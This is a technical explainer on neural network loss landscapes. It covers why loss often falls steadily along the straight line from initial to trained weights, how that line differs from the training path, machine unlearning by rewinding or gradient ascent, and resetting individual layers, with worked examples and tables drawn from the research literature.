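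For ordinary networks, the evidence linking Gauss length to MLI is a correlation. In the optimizer-switching experiment on MNIST, the networks trained only with SGD had an average Gauss length of 0.53 at a learning rate of 0.001, 1.14 at 0.03 and 2.91 at 0.1. All of them satisfied MLI, even though 2.91 is well above the theorem's threshold of π/2 (about 1.57), so staying below the threshold is sufficient for a steady fall in loss but far from necessary. The runs that switched to Adam broke MLI and had average Gauss lengths between 6.8 and 7.5.

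Batch normalization also appears to bend the output curves. Lucas and colleagues compared two Fashion-MNIST networks that differed only in whether they used batch normalization, both with near-perfect training accuracy. The network without it had nearly straight output curves and satisfied MLI, but the other had neither property.

This measure is hard to separate from the distance the weights move. A power law relates the two fairly closely for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers (R² = 0.62) and for networks that learn to reconstruct MNIST images (0.71), though less so for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both 0.40). The theorem also concerns squared error on one example, while experiments average over a dataset and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. The average loss can fall steadily even if the loss on some examples rises. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't explain why the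 outputs are nearly straight. For deep nonlinear networks, nearly straight outputs are guaranteed only in the very wide, lazy case.

### Depth and the plateau

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. In a network of r layers without biases (the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums), multiplying all the weights by α therefore multiplies the output by α once per layer, or αʳ in total. A bias in the last layer passes through no further layers, so it shrinks only by α. If the initial weights are small enough to ignore and the biases start at zero, the output on the line is approximately

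αʳ × (signal from the trained weights) + α × (trained last-layer bias).

With ten layers, the signal at α = 0.5 has 0.1% of its final strength, while the bias has 50%. At α = 0.8, the signal has 10.7% and the bias 80%. As an invented example, suppose a trained ten-label classifier's signal always puts the correct label 10 points ahead of the others, and one label also has a bias 0.5 above the rest.

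| α | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct label from the signal | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 3.49 | 10 |
| Lead of the favored label from its bias | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Loss if all biases were zero | 2.29 | 2.05 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.0004 |

Until α reaches about 0.72, the bias outweighs the signal and the network gives every image the same label, so its error is 90%. In a network with four layers and the same final numbers, the signal would overtake the bias at about 0.37, so extra depth lengthens the plateau.

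The bottom row shows that a plateau in the loss doesn't require biases. For most of the line, the outputs are too close to zero to move the probabilities far from an even guess. But without biases, the error in this example would be zero at every α above 0, because shrinking all the outputs by the same factor doesn't change which is largest.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* proves a general version for networks with at least three layers, using either ReLUs or no activation function, and with biases only in the last layer. Let V be the most that any trained weight matrix can stretch its input, δ the corresponding limit for the initial matrices, and Δ the gap between the largest and second-largest trained biases. On a balanced dataset with k labels and inputs of length at most 1, if δ is small enough, the error is exactly 1 − 1/k for every α from δ/Δ up to approximately

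(Δ / 2Vʳ)^(1/(r−1)).

In the invented example, Δ is 0.5 and 10 replaces 2Vʳ, which again gives 0.72. In the very short interval before δ/Δ, the random initial weights can have a larger effect than the tiny bias, so the theorem does not determine the error there.

The second half of the theorem shows that, for any small positive ε, the average loss stays above log k − 2eε until α reaches ε^(1/r)/V, again provided that δ is small enough. Here log k is the loss from assigning equal probability to all k classes, and e is about 2.718. The matching upper bound grows slightly with α, so the loss could still rise a little on the plateau. The theorem therefore proves that the plateau exists, but not that these networks satisfy MLI.

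### Why balanced data gives unequal biases

The theorem assumes a gap between the biases, but it isn't obvious why one would form when the biases all start at zero and every label is equally common. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* attributes the gap to the order in which the network learns the labels. At each moment, training raises a label's bias if the label's average predicted probability is below its actual frequency, and lowers the bias if that probability is above it.

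At the start, a network with ten labels gives each a probability of about 10%, which matches the data. Suppose it learns to recognize the digit 1 first. It then gives the label 1 nearly 100% on images of a 1 and still about 10% on everything else, for an average of 19%. Since only 10% of images show a 1, training lowers that label's bias. The other labels now average only 9% each, so training raises their biases. Training lowers each label's bias in the same way once the network has learned it, and the label learned last ends up with the largest bias.

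The proof of this uses a simplified model in which each label's score is a weighted sum of the inputs raised to the power r, plus a bias. The labels have perpendicular features, with a little noise. Training from small random weights reaches zero error and produces a substantial bias gap with probability at least 0.99. Chance differences in the initial weights determine which labels the model learns first. The proof also shows that the loss in this model falls strictly over the final part of the line.

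The same study tests the role of biases on real images, using a ten-layer fully connected network for MNIST and a VGG-16 without batch normalization for CIFAR-100. Networks with biases, even if only in the last layer, had a much longer error plateau than networks without any, but the loss curves were similar. The researchers then kept the biases but multiplied those in layer h by αʰ, so that they shrank at the same rate as the signal. This greatly shortened the error plateau and left the loss curve unchanged, as the simple calculation predicts.

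The evidence for the order of learning is weaker. The biases matched the order in which the network had learned the digits in one experiment with two digits and another with three, but the researchers sometimes saw exceptions elsewhere, which they suspect are partly due to similarities between the features of different classes. Their theory also requires small initial weights, while the CIFAR-100 networks had a plateau when they started from weights of ordinary size. The signal probably still depends on a high power of α for those networks, but no one has proved this.

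### A shrunken network with added noise

The mixture αθ_T + (1−α)θ₀ can also be seen as the trained network with all its weights shrunk, plus the initial weights scaled by 1−α, which act as noise. In *MLI Formula*, Tao, Li and Zhan (2024) argue that the error falls steadily as α rises because shrinking the trained weights does little harm and the noise fades.

How much shrinking harms a network depends on its architecture. Without biases or batch normalization, shrinking leaves every predicted label unchanged. With batch normalization and recomputed statistics, each normalized layer divides by the standard deviation of its signal, which cancels the shrinkage. With biases but no batch normalization, predicted labels can change because the biases and the signal shrink at different rates.

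If shrinking the weights had no effect on the labels, we could divide the weights at α by α, and the network would label images exactly as θ_T + ((1−α)/α)θ₀ does. The multiple of the initial weights added to the trained network is 0.25 at α = 0.8, 1 at α = 0.5, and 4 at α = 0.2. Moving back along the line would then be the same as adding a fixed noise vector in growing amounts, and MLI would hold if the network only got worse as the noise grew.

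Tao and colleagues checked this on four image classifiers, two of them with batch normalization. The test error fell steadily when they replaced θ₀ with zeros, which keeps the shrinking but removes the noise. With batch normalization, the shrunken networks performed almost as well as the full-size ones even at fairly small α. The error also fell steadily when they set every initial weight to the same constant or multiplied the original initial weights by various factors.

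In these tests, Tao and colleagues made the plateau longer by scaling up the initial weights while keeping the trained weights fixed, so they were only adding more noise. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* describes networks trained from smaller weights, which changes both ends of the line.

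Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics, instead of interpolating the stored ones or leaving them at their final values, shortened the plateau. It also removed the barriers on lines that start from slightly later checkpoints, at least for the VGG-16 and ResNet-20 that they tested. Some of the barriers that Frankle reported on such lines may therefore have come from mismatched statistics.

Tao and colleagues attribute failures of MLI to the networks' biases. In ResNet-20s for CIFAR-100, a large learning rate or the Adam optimizer produced both a barrier and a wider spread of bias values. This is only a correlation, since they did not test whether narrowing that spread removes the barrier. Both training choices also move the weights farther from their initial values.

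The weak part of their account is the assumption about noise. Some noise vectors don't make the network worse, and their own example is a small step down the gradient. They say it is hard to prove which vectors do make it worse, and they rely on experiments with the ones they tried. Their evidence is also mainly test errors, but the loss can change even when the predicted labels are perfectly scale-invariant, as the loss row of the table above illustrates.

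### Lines from unrelated initial weights

Lucas and colleagues found that lines from unrelated initial weights usually have the same shape as the original line. Tao and colleagues confirmed this on all four of their classifiers, which weakens any explanation that depends on how the initial and trained weights are paired.

This is a particular problem for the small-movement argument. An unrelated starting point is almost perpendicular to the true one, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times the length of either. For the ResNet-18 that moved least in Vlaar and Frankle's tests, the unrelated point would be about six times as far from the trained weights as the true starting point. An expansion that is accurate over the shorter distance may not be accurate over the longer one.

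Lucas and colleagues also broke the pairing between the two ends without using new random weights. They randomly reordered the units within layers, along with their connections, at only one end of the line. This changed the weights along the line but not the function the network computed at either end. MLI still held for their MNIST networks.

The initialization scheme can matter even if the particular draw doesn't. For one ResNet, the barrier on the line disappeared when Lucas and colleagues kept the trained weights but drew new initial weights from the scheme in which each block initially passes its input through unchanged. The trained weights alone therefore do not determine whether there is a barrier.

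Vlaar and Frankle give two exceptions. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, and the loss fell steadily along lines from any random starting point. When they trained the same architecture in the same way on a small artificial dataset of points arranged in spirals, the loss along the line from the true initial weights rose above its initial value before falling. Lines from other random weights had even higher barriers, so the true starting point had some advantage.

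The other exception is a ResNet-18 that was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10. The loss fell steadily along the line from the ImageNet weights to the final weights, but the line from new random weights had a plateau. The ImageNet weights, where training on CIFAR-10 started, already contained useful features, unlike the random weights.

For networks that start from random weights, these results favor explanations based on the trained weights and the general type of starting point. Explanations that rely on depth, biases or scale invariance are all of this kind. The training run still matters because it produces the trained weights. A large learning rate or a different optimizer can lead to weights that have a barrier on the line from almost any random start.

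### High-dimensional landscapes in general

High dimensionality alone does not explain why the loss can fall steadily along a line to the trained weights, even from starting points that training never used. Convex functions fall steadily along any line to their minimum, in any number of dimensions, but other functions may not. For example, a function with millions of dimensions can depend only on the distance from its minimum and have a ridge surrounding it, which every line to the minimum from outside the ridge must cross.

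Random landscapes are a more interesting test, and physicists can calculate their typical shape. Pacco, Biroli and Ros (2023), in *Curvature-driven pathways interpolating between stationary points*, study a model of glass whose energy is a random cubic function of many coordinates, restricted to a sphere. They calculate the energy along the shortest path on the sphere between two minima. If the minima have energies ε₀ and ε₁ per coordinate and lie in perpendicular directions, the typical energy on the path is

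β³ε₀ + γ³ε₁, with β² + γ² = 1,

where γ goes from 0 to 1 along the path. For two minima with energies of −1.16, the energy halfway is about −0.82, which is a large barrier. The barrier gets higher as the minima get farther apart.

The algebra Pacco and colleagues use also applies to paths from a random point to a minimum, which they don't treat. A random point typically has an energy close to zero and is almost perpendicular to the minimum, and the remaining cross terms average out, leaving γ³ε₁. The energy therefore falls all the way along the path, but slowly at first. At γ = 0.5, it has fallen by only an eighth of the total drop. A typical path of this kind has no barrier, even though the landscape isn't convex and has an enormous number of separate minima. The flat beginning comes from the cubic energy, much as the plateau in a deep network comes from αʳ.

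Neural networks show the same contrast. Lucas and colleagues trained ten Fashion-MNIST classifiers and found no barriers between any of the initial weights and any of the trained weights, but found barriers between pairs of trained networks. The resemblance is limited because a neural network's loss depends on structured data and is not a random cubic function. Pacco and colleagues distinguish their landscapes, which have isolated minima, from those of machine learning, which have many flat minima separated by low barriers.

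In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019), Fort and Jastrzebski instead take the barrier-free line as a sign that the landscape has long directions in which the loss changes slowly. In their toy model, the low-loss weights form many overlapping slabs, which are very long in most directions and thin in a few. The loss is the distance to the nearest slab. Gradient descent moves straight toward that slab, so the loss falls linearly with the distance travelled. Two networks that end in different slabs have a barrier on the straight line between them, but a bent path through where the slabs cross avoids it.

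This model reproduces the steady fall in loss and the barriers between trained networks, but it has no plateau because its loss falls at a constant rate. Fort and Jastrzebski built it to match known experimental results, including the barrier-free line, so its agreement with that result is not independent evidence.

The measured lines also end where training stopped, which may not be a minimum. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* notes in its review of earlier work that the Hessian there often has negative eigenvalues, which rules out a minimum. If training had continued to an actual minimum much farther away, the line to it might have had a barrier. Existing experiments measure the loss between random weights and the points that optimizers reach in practice, which may be unusually easy to reach in a straight line.

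## How does moving straight back differ from retracing the training path?

Retracing the training path takes a network back through earlier states that also worked, so its loss usually rises slowly at first. On the straight line, the loss can rise sharply close to the trained weights, because the line passes through mixtures of the initial and trained weights that training never visited. Computing the line requires only those two sets of weights, but the path normally can't be worked out from the trained weights alone.

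### A curved valley

A made-up loss with two weights, x and y, shows the difference:

f(x, y) = 100(y − x²)² + (1 − x)².

This is the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimizers. Its minimum, which will be the trained point, is at (1, 1), where the loss is zero. The first term is large wherever y is far from x², so the low-loss points lie in a narrow valley along the curve y = x². On the curve, the first term is zero and the second falls gently as x approaches 1.

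Suppose training starts at (−0.5, 3), where the loss is 758.5. Both terms shrink the whole way along the straight line to (1, 1), so this line satisfies MLI. The loss is 618 after a quarter of the distance, 376 halfway and 123 after three quarters.

Gradient descent first moves left, away from the trained point, because that is the steepest way down from the start. With a learning rate of 0.0005, five steps bring the weights to about (−1.52, 2.33). The loss there is only 6.4, but the distance to the trained point has grown from 2.5 to 2.85. Gradient descent then moves slowly along the valley floor. It passes close to (−1, 1) after roughly 1,700 steps and (0.2, 0.04) after roughly 3,400, and it takes more than 20,000 to get within 0.01 of the trained point.

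Now go back from the trained point by each route and compare the loss at equal distances from it:

| Distance from the trained point | Loss on the straight line | Loss on the valley floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 376 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 657 | 4 |

The Hessian at the trained point, (1, 1), explains the gap. The loss has a curvature of about 1,002 across the valley and 0.4 along it. Retracing the training path starts in the flat direction, while the straight line back starts only 27 degrees from the steep direction.

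The point (−1, 1), where the loss is 4, can serve as a checkpoint. The straight line from there to (1, 1) keeps y at 1 and cuts across the inside of the bend, where the loss climbs to about 101 near x = 0. The line therefore has a barrier of height 97, even though the loss fell throughout training between the same two points.

The line from the starting point also crosses a region of high loss inside the bend, and the loss there is even higher. The line has no barrier only because it starts at a higher loss still. So when a line starts at a very high loss, the absence of a barrier is weak evidence about the region it crosses.

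### Lines from later checkpoints

Frankle looked for this pattern in real networks by drawing lines to the trained weights from checkpoints as well as from the initial weights. He used checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and then at every thousandth step. On his MNIST network, the loss stayed convex along the lines from later checkpoints, and from step 1,000 onward it was flat. On the three larger networks, barriers appeared along the lines from checkpoints almost as soon as training began, and disappeared along the lines from later ones.

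| Network | Steps in the full run | Barriers begin at about step | No barrier after about step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

Sixteen steps are less than 0.03% of the run. The barriers lasted until training was 3% complete for ResNet-20, 13% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50.

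These barriers may mean that SGD takes poor steps early on that put obstacles between it and its eventual endpoint. Frankle's other explanation, that the line from the initial weights is a trivial test, is quite plausible because of the plateau. Suppose a ten-label classifier starts at a loss of 2.30, and the loss stays near 2.30 for most of the line. If a few steps of training lower the loss at the starting end to 2.10 and the loss in the middle stays near 2.30, the new line has a barrier of 0.20 only because its starting point is lower.

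Tao and colleagues removed such barriers from a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 by recomputing the batch-normalization statistics. That leaves Frankle's ResNet-50 as the main evidence from his experiments for a curved path, and nobody seems to have repeated the ResNet-50 measurement with recomputed statistics.

A barrier can also separate two late checkpoints of one run. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained networks to recognize diseases in chest X-rays. The networks eventually began to overfit, so the checkpoint that did best on new images came before the final one. Performance dipped slightly on the straight line between these two checkpoints when the network had started from random weights, but not when it had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

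### The ground between the line and the path

An appendix to *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* examines how far SGD's path strays from the line through the initial and trained weights. For each weight setting on the path, the researchers found the nearest point on that line. They then measured how far along the line that point lies and how far it is from the weight setting.

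For a maxout network on MNIST, the part along the line made up at least two thirds of the length of the weight vector throughout training. This does not show that the path stayed close to the line, because perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If the part along the line is two thirds of the total length, the perpendicular part is about 0.75 of it, slightly more than the part along the line.

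The researchers also measured the loss on the segments joining the path to the line, and placed them side by side to make a surface. Most of the surfaces resembled that of a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then another, with loss (1 − w₁w₂)². These surfaces curve downward near the initial weights and upward near the trained ones, with no obstacle between the path and the line. Of the exceptions, the narrow canyon that confined SGD in the maxout network with altered training images is most like the valley example.

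Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found no sign that local minima or saddle points slowed SGD down. They suspected noisy gradients and poor conditioning instead. Poor conditioning means that the curvature differs greatly between directions. The optimizer has to take steps small enough for the steep directions, so it makes very slow progress along the flat ones. This is why the two-weight example needs more than 20,000 steps even though it has no local minimum to get stuck in.

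### Why pictures of the path mislead

If you plot a path's distance from the straight line between its endpoints against its progress along that line, you get a smooth arc for almost any path in a high-dimensional space. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe showed this by making the same plot for random walks.

The arc appears because random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the walk is about √t from its start after t steps. If the walk has T steps in total, it has by then moved about t/√T along the straight line from its start to its endpoint, and it is about √(t(1 − t/T)) away from that line. Plotted against each other, these two distances form a half circle with the line as its diameter. For a walk of 10,000 steps, the line has length 100, and the walk is 50 away from it at the halfway point. A half circle in a plot of real training is therefore not evidence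 that the optimizer went around an obstacle.

Many published pictures use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the direction in which the saved weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two directions gives a flat picture of the path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this procedure does to a random walk. In the limit of many steps and far more dimensions than steps, direction number k accounts for a share of the variation equal to

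6/(π²k²).

The first direction therefore accounts for 61% and the second for 15%. The walk used a new direction at every step, even though these figures make its path look nearly two-dimensional.

The shape in the picture is just as misleading, because it looks like a path along the floor of a curved valley when there is no valley. At step t of n, the walk's position in direction k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). With s = πt/n, the positions in the first two directions are proportional to cos s and cos 2s. Since cos 2s = 2cos² s − 1, they trace a parabola.

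To compare this with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 without batch normalization on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They recorded the weights at every step during three stretches of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end. The PCA plots of the middle stretch looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first direction accounted for more of the variation, which suggests a steady drift on top of the random motion. So the drift is probably real, but PCA would produce the curves in these plots even from a random walk.

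The same study treats a random walk inside a bowl, a rough model of the end of training. At each step the weights move a fraction a of the way toward the minimum and then take a random step of length 1. In many dimensions they settle at a distance of about

1/√(a(2 − a))

from the minimum and practically never return to it. With a = 0.01, that distance is about 7.

Here the loss is lower along the straight line than along the training path. Two widely separated points on such a walk lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the minimum, so the point halfway between them is only 0.71 times as far from the minimum as they are. If the bowl is quadratic with equal curvature in every direction, the excess loss at that halfway point is half the excess loss on the path. This may partly explain why Frankle found no barriers on lines from late checkpoints.

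### Moving one layer back by each route

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang directly compared the two routes for one part of a network at a time. They call each part a module, which is a single layer in some networks and can be a block of layers in a ResNet.

They moved one module back toward its initial weights and left all the others at their trained values. The module followed a straight line on the "direct path", and on the "optimization path" it took the values it had held at successive checkpoints. At each point they added Gaussian noise to the module, in proportion to the size of its weights, and measured how much noise they could add before performance suffered. A wide valley in their plots is a stretch where the module tolerated a lot of noise.

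Neyshabur and colleagues followed both routes back from the final weights and from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and found the best checkpoint more useful as a starting point. The valleys became narrower from the network's input toward its output. For networks trained from random weights, the width of the valley also changed at a transition point partway back. They suggest that the module may have moved from one basin to another during training, but say this is unclear.

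They found both routes informative and did not report that either was consistently safer. This makes sense because their optimization path combines an old version of one module with the final versions of all the others, a combination that never existed during training. The individual weights on the training path worked because of what the other weights were at the time. In the valley example, the full checkpoint at (0.2, 0.04) has a loss of 0.64, but setting only x back to 0.2 and leaving y at 1 gives a loss of about 93.

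### Where on the path the loss falls

However different the two routes are, the total change in loss is the same on both. It depends only on the endpoints:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ.

The integral adds up the slope times the distance moved along a route from θ₀ to θ_T. *LCA* (Lan, Liu et al., 2019) uses this equation to divide the fall in loss among individual weights, a method called Loss Change Allocation. At each training step, a weight's share is its movement multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The share is negative if the movement helped lower the loss and positive if it pushed the loss up.

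The total change in loss is the same on both routes, but each parameter's share of it depends on the route. In the valley example, the loss falls by 758.5 either way. On the straight line, the movement of y accounts for 700 of this, or 92%. On the path that gradient descent takes with very small steps, the movement of x accounts for almost three quarters.

A real training step is too long for one slope to describe well. Lan and colleagues therefore combined the slopes at the beginning, middle and end of each step, and split the step further where the error was too large. Each slope required the gradient over the whole training set, so they used only two small networks for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

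In a typical step, only slightly more than half of the weights moved in a way that lowered the loss. The share was highest, at 57.8%, for a fully connected MNIST network trained by SGD with momentum. It was 50.7% for a ResNet-20 trained the same way on CIFAR-10, and 50.3% for the ResNet-20 trained with Adam. Most weights lowered the loss in about half of the steps and raised it in the other half, so no one group of weights produced all of the reduction. In the ResNet-20 trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average.

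The training path is therefore full of back-and-forth movement that the straight line leaves out. Much of that movement cancels out, and the loss falls because the helpful changes slightly outweigh the harmful ones.

Whole layers can also raise the loss. In ten runs of the ResNet-20 with SGD, Lan and colleagues added up each layer's contribution to the change in loss over all of training, and found that the first and last layers consistently raised it. Freezing the first layer at its initial weights didn't lower the loss overall, because the other layers then reduced it by less. Freezing the last layer did lower the final training loss.

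Their explanation is that the last layer reacts too late. SGD with momentum moves the weights according to an average of recent gradients, and at the usual setting of 0.9 that average is about nine steps out of date. By the time the last layer responds to it, the other layers have changed. To test this, the researchers progressively reduced the last layer's momentum so that it responded to more recent gradients. The last layer went from hurting to helping, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, and the neighboring layers began to hurt instead.

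This is good evidence that timing matters in that network, but the pattern isn't universal. All layers helped in the two main MNIST networks trained with SGD and in one of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam. The shares also don't show that a layer's final weights are bad, because they depend on the route. A layer that hurt along the training path could be credited with lowering the loss on the straight line.

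### Why the trained weights don't reveal the path

Going uphill from the trained weights may look like a way to run training backwards, since gradient descent went downhill. It doesn't work, because the slope has changed in the meantime. A training step uses the slope at the old weights, so undoing it means solving for those weights:

θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + η∇L(θₜ).

The unknown θₜ appears on both sides. Gradient ascent avoids this difficulty by using the slope at θₜ₊₁, which is a different slope.

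Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl in a single weight, and each training step halves the weight. One step takes it from 1 to 0.5. The slope at 0.5 is half the slope at 1, so a step of gradient ascent brings the weight back only to 0.75. After ten steps down and ten steps up, it is at 0.056 instead of 1.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, show how to solve the equation properly. The old weights are the ones that minimize

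−L(θ) + ‖θ − θₜ₊₁‖²/(2η).

This is called the proximal point method. The second term keeps the answer close to the current weights. If η is smaller than 1 divided by the largest curvature, the expression is convex and has a single minimum, so a computer can find it reliably. The method applies to gradient descent on the full dataset. With SGD, one would also need to know which examples were in each batch, and in what order.

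Even a correct method becomes inaccurate over many steps, because training shrinks differences in steep directions and reversing it magnifies them. In the valley example with a learning rate of 0.0005, each step near the trained point halves the distance from the valley floor, so each reversed step doubles any error in that direction. Computers commonly store numbers to a precision of about one part in 10¹⁶. An error of that size would grow as large as the weights after 53 doublings, and the path has more than 20,000 steps. If training had reached the minimum exactly, even perfect arithmetic wouldn't help, because the gradient there is zero and the reversed steps would never leave it.

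Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, studied how to retrace training for SGD with momentum. They wanted to calculate how settings such as the learning rate affect the final result, which requires going back through the whole run, but saving every step would take too much memory.

Momentum makes the algebra easier because the optimizer keeps a velocity for each weight, equal to the weight's change in the last step. Subtracting the velocities from the current weights directly gives the previous weights, and the gradient at those weights can then be used to compute the previous velocities. With exact arithmetic, repeating these two steps recovers the entire path, provided that the final weights, the final velocities and the order of the batches are all available.

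In practice the procedure "fails utterly", as they put it. Each training step multiplies the velocity by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and rounding then discards the last digits. Reversing a step divides the velocity by 0.9, so over 100 steps a rounding error grows by a factor of about 38,000. The reversed run ends far from the initial weights and usually produces numbers too large for the computer to represent.

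Maclaurin and colleagues argue that better arithmetic can't avoid this, because optimization has to discard information. An ideal optimizer would reach the same best solution from every starting point, so you couldn't tell from the solution where it had started. They therefore store only the digits that rounding would discard. At a momentum of 0.9, this takes about 0.15 bits per weight per step, roughly 200 times less than saving each weight in full. For a network whose weights fill 1 GB, a run of 10,000 steps would need about 50 GB instead of 10 terabytes. They demonstrated the method on small problems, including networks trained for only 100 steps.

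### Undoing part of training

Reversing training now matters in practice for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data, for example after someone asks a company to delete their records. Ideally, the network then behaves as if it had never been trained on those data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

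A common shortcut is gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that this is not the inverse of training, because what a language model learns from some data depends on the path its training has taken. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, warn that gradient ascent is prone to "catastrophic collapse", in which the model gets much worse at general tasks. They instead train the model to memorize the unwanted data even better, then move the weights in the opposite direction.

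Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested how much the training path matters. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four orders. One dataset taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and its position varied from first to last. The researchers then used the same procedure to make every model unlearn that dataset.

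The results depended heavily on the order of the training data. Gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal data came first in training, but by only 2.9 when they came last. In all five models, forgetting under gradient ascent was slowest when the data to be forgotten came last. The effect of unlearning on accuracy at grade-school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20% between orders.

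The most recent stage of training was the hardest to undo, but it should have been the easiest if gradient ascent retraced the training path. This may be partly because the model fits its latest data closely, so the slope of the loss on those data is small and ascent starts slowly.

For linear models, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap can grow exponentially. Take two models that have learned from the same datasets in opposite orders, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same data, the difference is

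Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I leaves a vector unchanged and M depends on the step size and the data to be forgotten. Any difference in a direction that affects the predictions on those data grows by a constant factor at every step. The two models' predictions on new data move apart as well, so at most one of them can stay close to a model retrained without the data. The result concerns methods that see only the data to be forgotten, and the researchers don't extend it to methods that also use the rest of the training set.

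*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step of gradient ascent is enough to unlearn one training example in a linear model or a two-layer network. This doesn't conflict with the result of Yu and colleagues, because reducing a network's overfitting to one example is much easier than going back through a stage of training.

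Saved checkpoints avoid the problem of reversing training. Mu and Klabjan's method loads a checkpoint from earlier in the run, trains from there without the unwanted data, and adds Gaussian noise to the weights to hide any remaining influence of that data. The further back the checkpoint, the less noise the method needs for the same guarantee. Going back to the initial weights is the same as retraining from scratch and needs no noise.

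In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, then removed a few celebrities from the training data. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for guessing.

| Network | AUC on the removed faces | AUC on test faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Further training from the final weights, without the removed faces | 0.998 | 0.985 |
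| Return to a checkpoint, with 74% of the training steps repeated | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Full retraining | 0.946 | 0.984 |

Further training from the final weights changed almost nothing, while going back to a checkpoint had a clear effect. But that effect was larger than that of full retraining, which is supposed to be the ideal, and the score on test faces also fell. The added noise probably caused some of the drop. In a second test on hospital records, no method changed the score on the removed data by more than about 0.003, so that test provides little evidence about which route is better.

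The theory gives a clearer reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. In a bowl-shaped landscape with a single minimum, training with and without the removed data leads to nearby endpoints, and further training from the final weights moves the network closer to where it would have ended without that data. In other landscapes the two runs can drift apart, and further training from the final weights may never bring them together. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend their guarantees to SGD and likewise find that continuing from the final weights can give tighter guarantees for strongly convex losses, while returning to a checkpoint is more suitable for nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks.

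A checkpoint can also be useful without replacing the final weights. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint of a language model from before it saw the unwanted data, fine-tune it on those data alone, and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the final weights. This moves the final model in a straight line, along a direction computed from an earlier point on the training path.

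This worked much better than measuring the change by fine-tuning the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned the data gives an imprecise estimate of their effect, because that effect has become mixed with everything else the model has learned. Checkpoints from shortly before the data appeared gave the best results, though some from hundreds of billions of words and word fragments earlier still worked.

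## Which layers can be moved back without harm?

In many trained image classifiers, some layers can be individually reset to their initial weights with almost no loss of accuracy, but resetting certain others lowers accuracy to chance. Layers near the input are usually among the sensitive ones. Most of the harmless layers can be reset safely only one at a time, and resetting all of them together often ruins the network's accuracy.

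### Resetting a single layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers for 100 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each one. They then loaded one layer's initial weights into the trained network, left every other layer as it was, and measured the test error without further training. For layer d of a network with D layers, they tested the weights

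(θ_T⁽¹⁾, …, θ₀⁽ᵈ⁾, …, θ_T⁽ᴰ⁾).

They called this re-initialization. They repeated it with weights from later checkpoints, and they used the term re-randomization for resetting a layer to new random values from the initialization distribution. They called a layer critical if resetting it did substantial damage. They called the other layers "ambient" at first and "robust" in the journal version (2022). They set no exact threshold because the two groups were easy to tell apart.

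The simplest network Zhang and colleagues tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. Its first layer was very sensitive to being reset to its initial weights, but resetting any one of the others had little effect. The upper layers were even more robust in wider networks. This trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify. The researchers conclude that a large network trained on an easy task does most of its learning in a few layers and uses the rest more or less as random transformations.

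VGG networks had more critical layers, again near the input. In ResNets, they were spread through the network, which is divided into several stages. The first block of each stage changes the size of the signal, so it can't simply add its input to its output as the other blocks do. Within each stage, the pattern of critical layers resembled that of a whole VGG.

The table gives test errors in percent. The "one block reset" column is an average over all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two columns give the errors of new networks that the researchers trained with all those blocks either frozen at their initial weights or removed.

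| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
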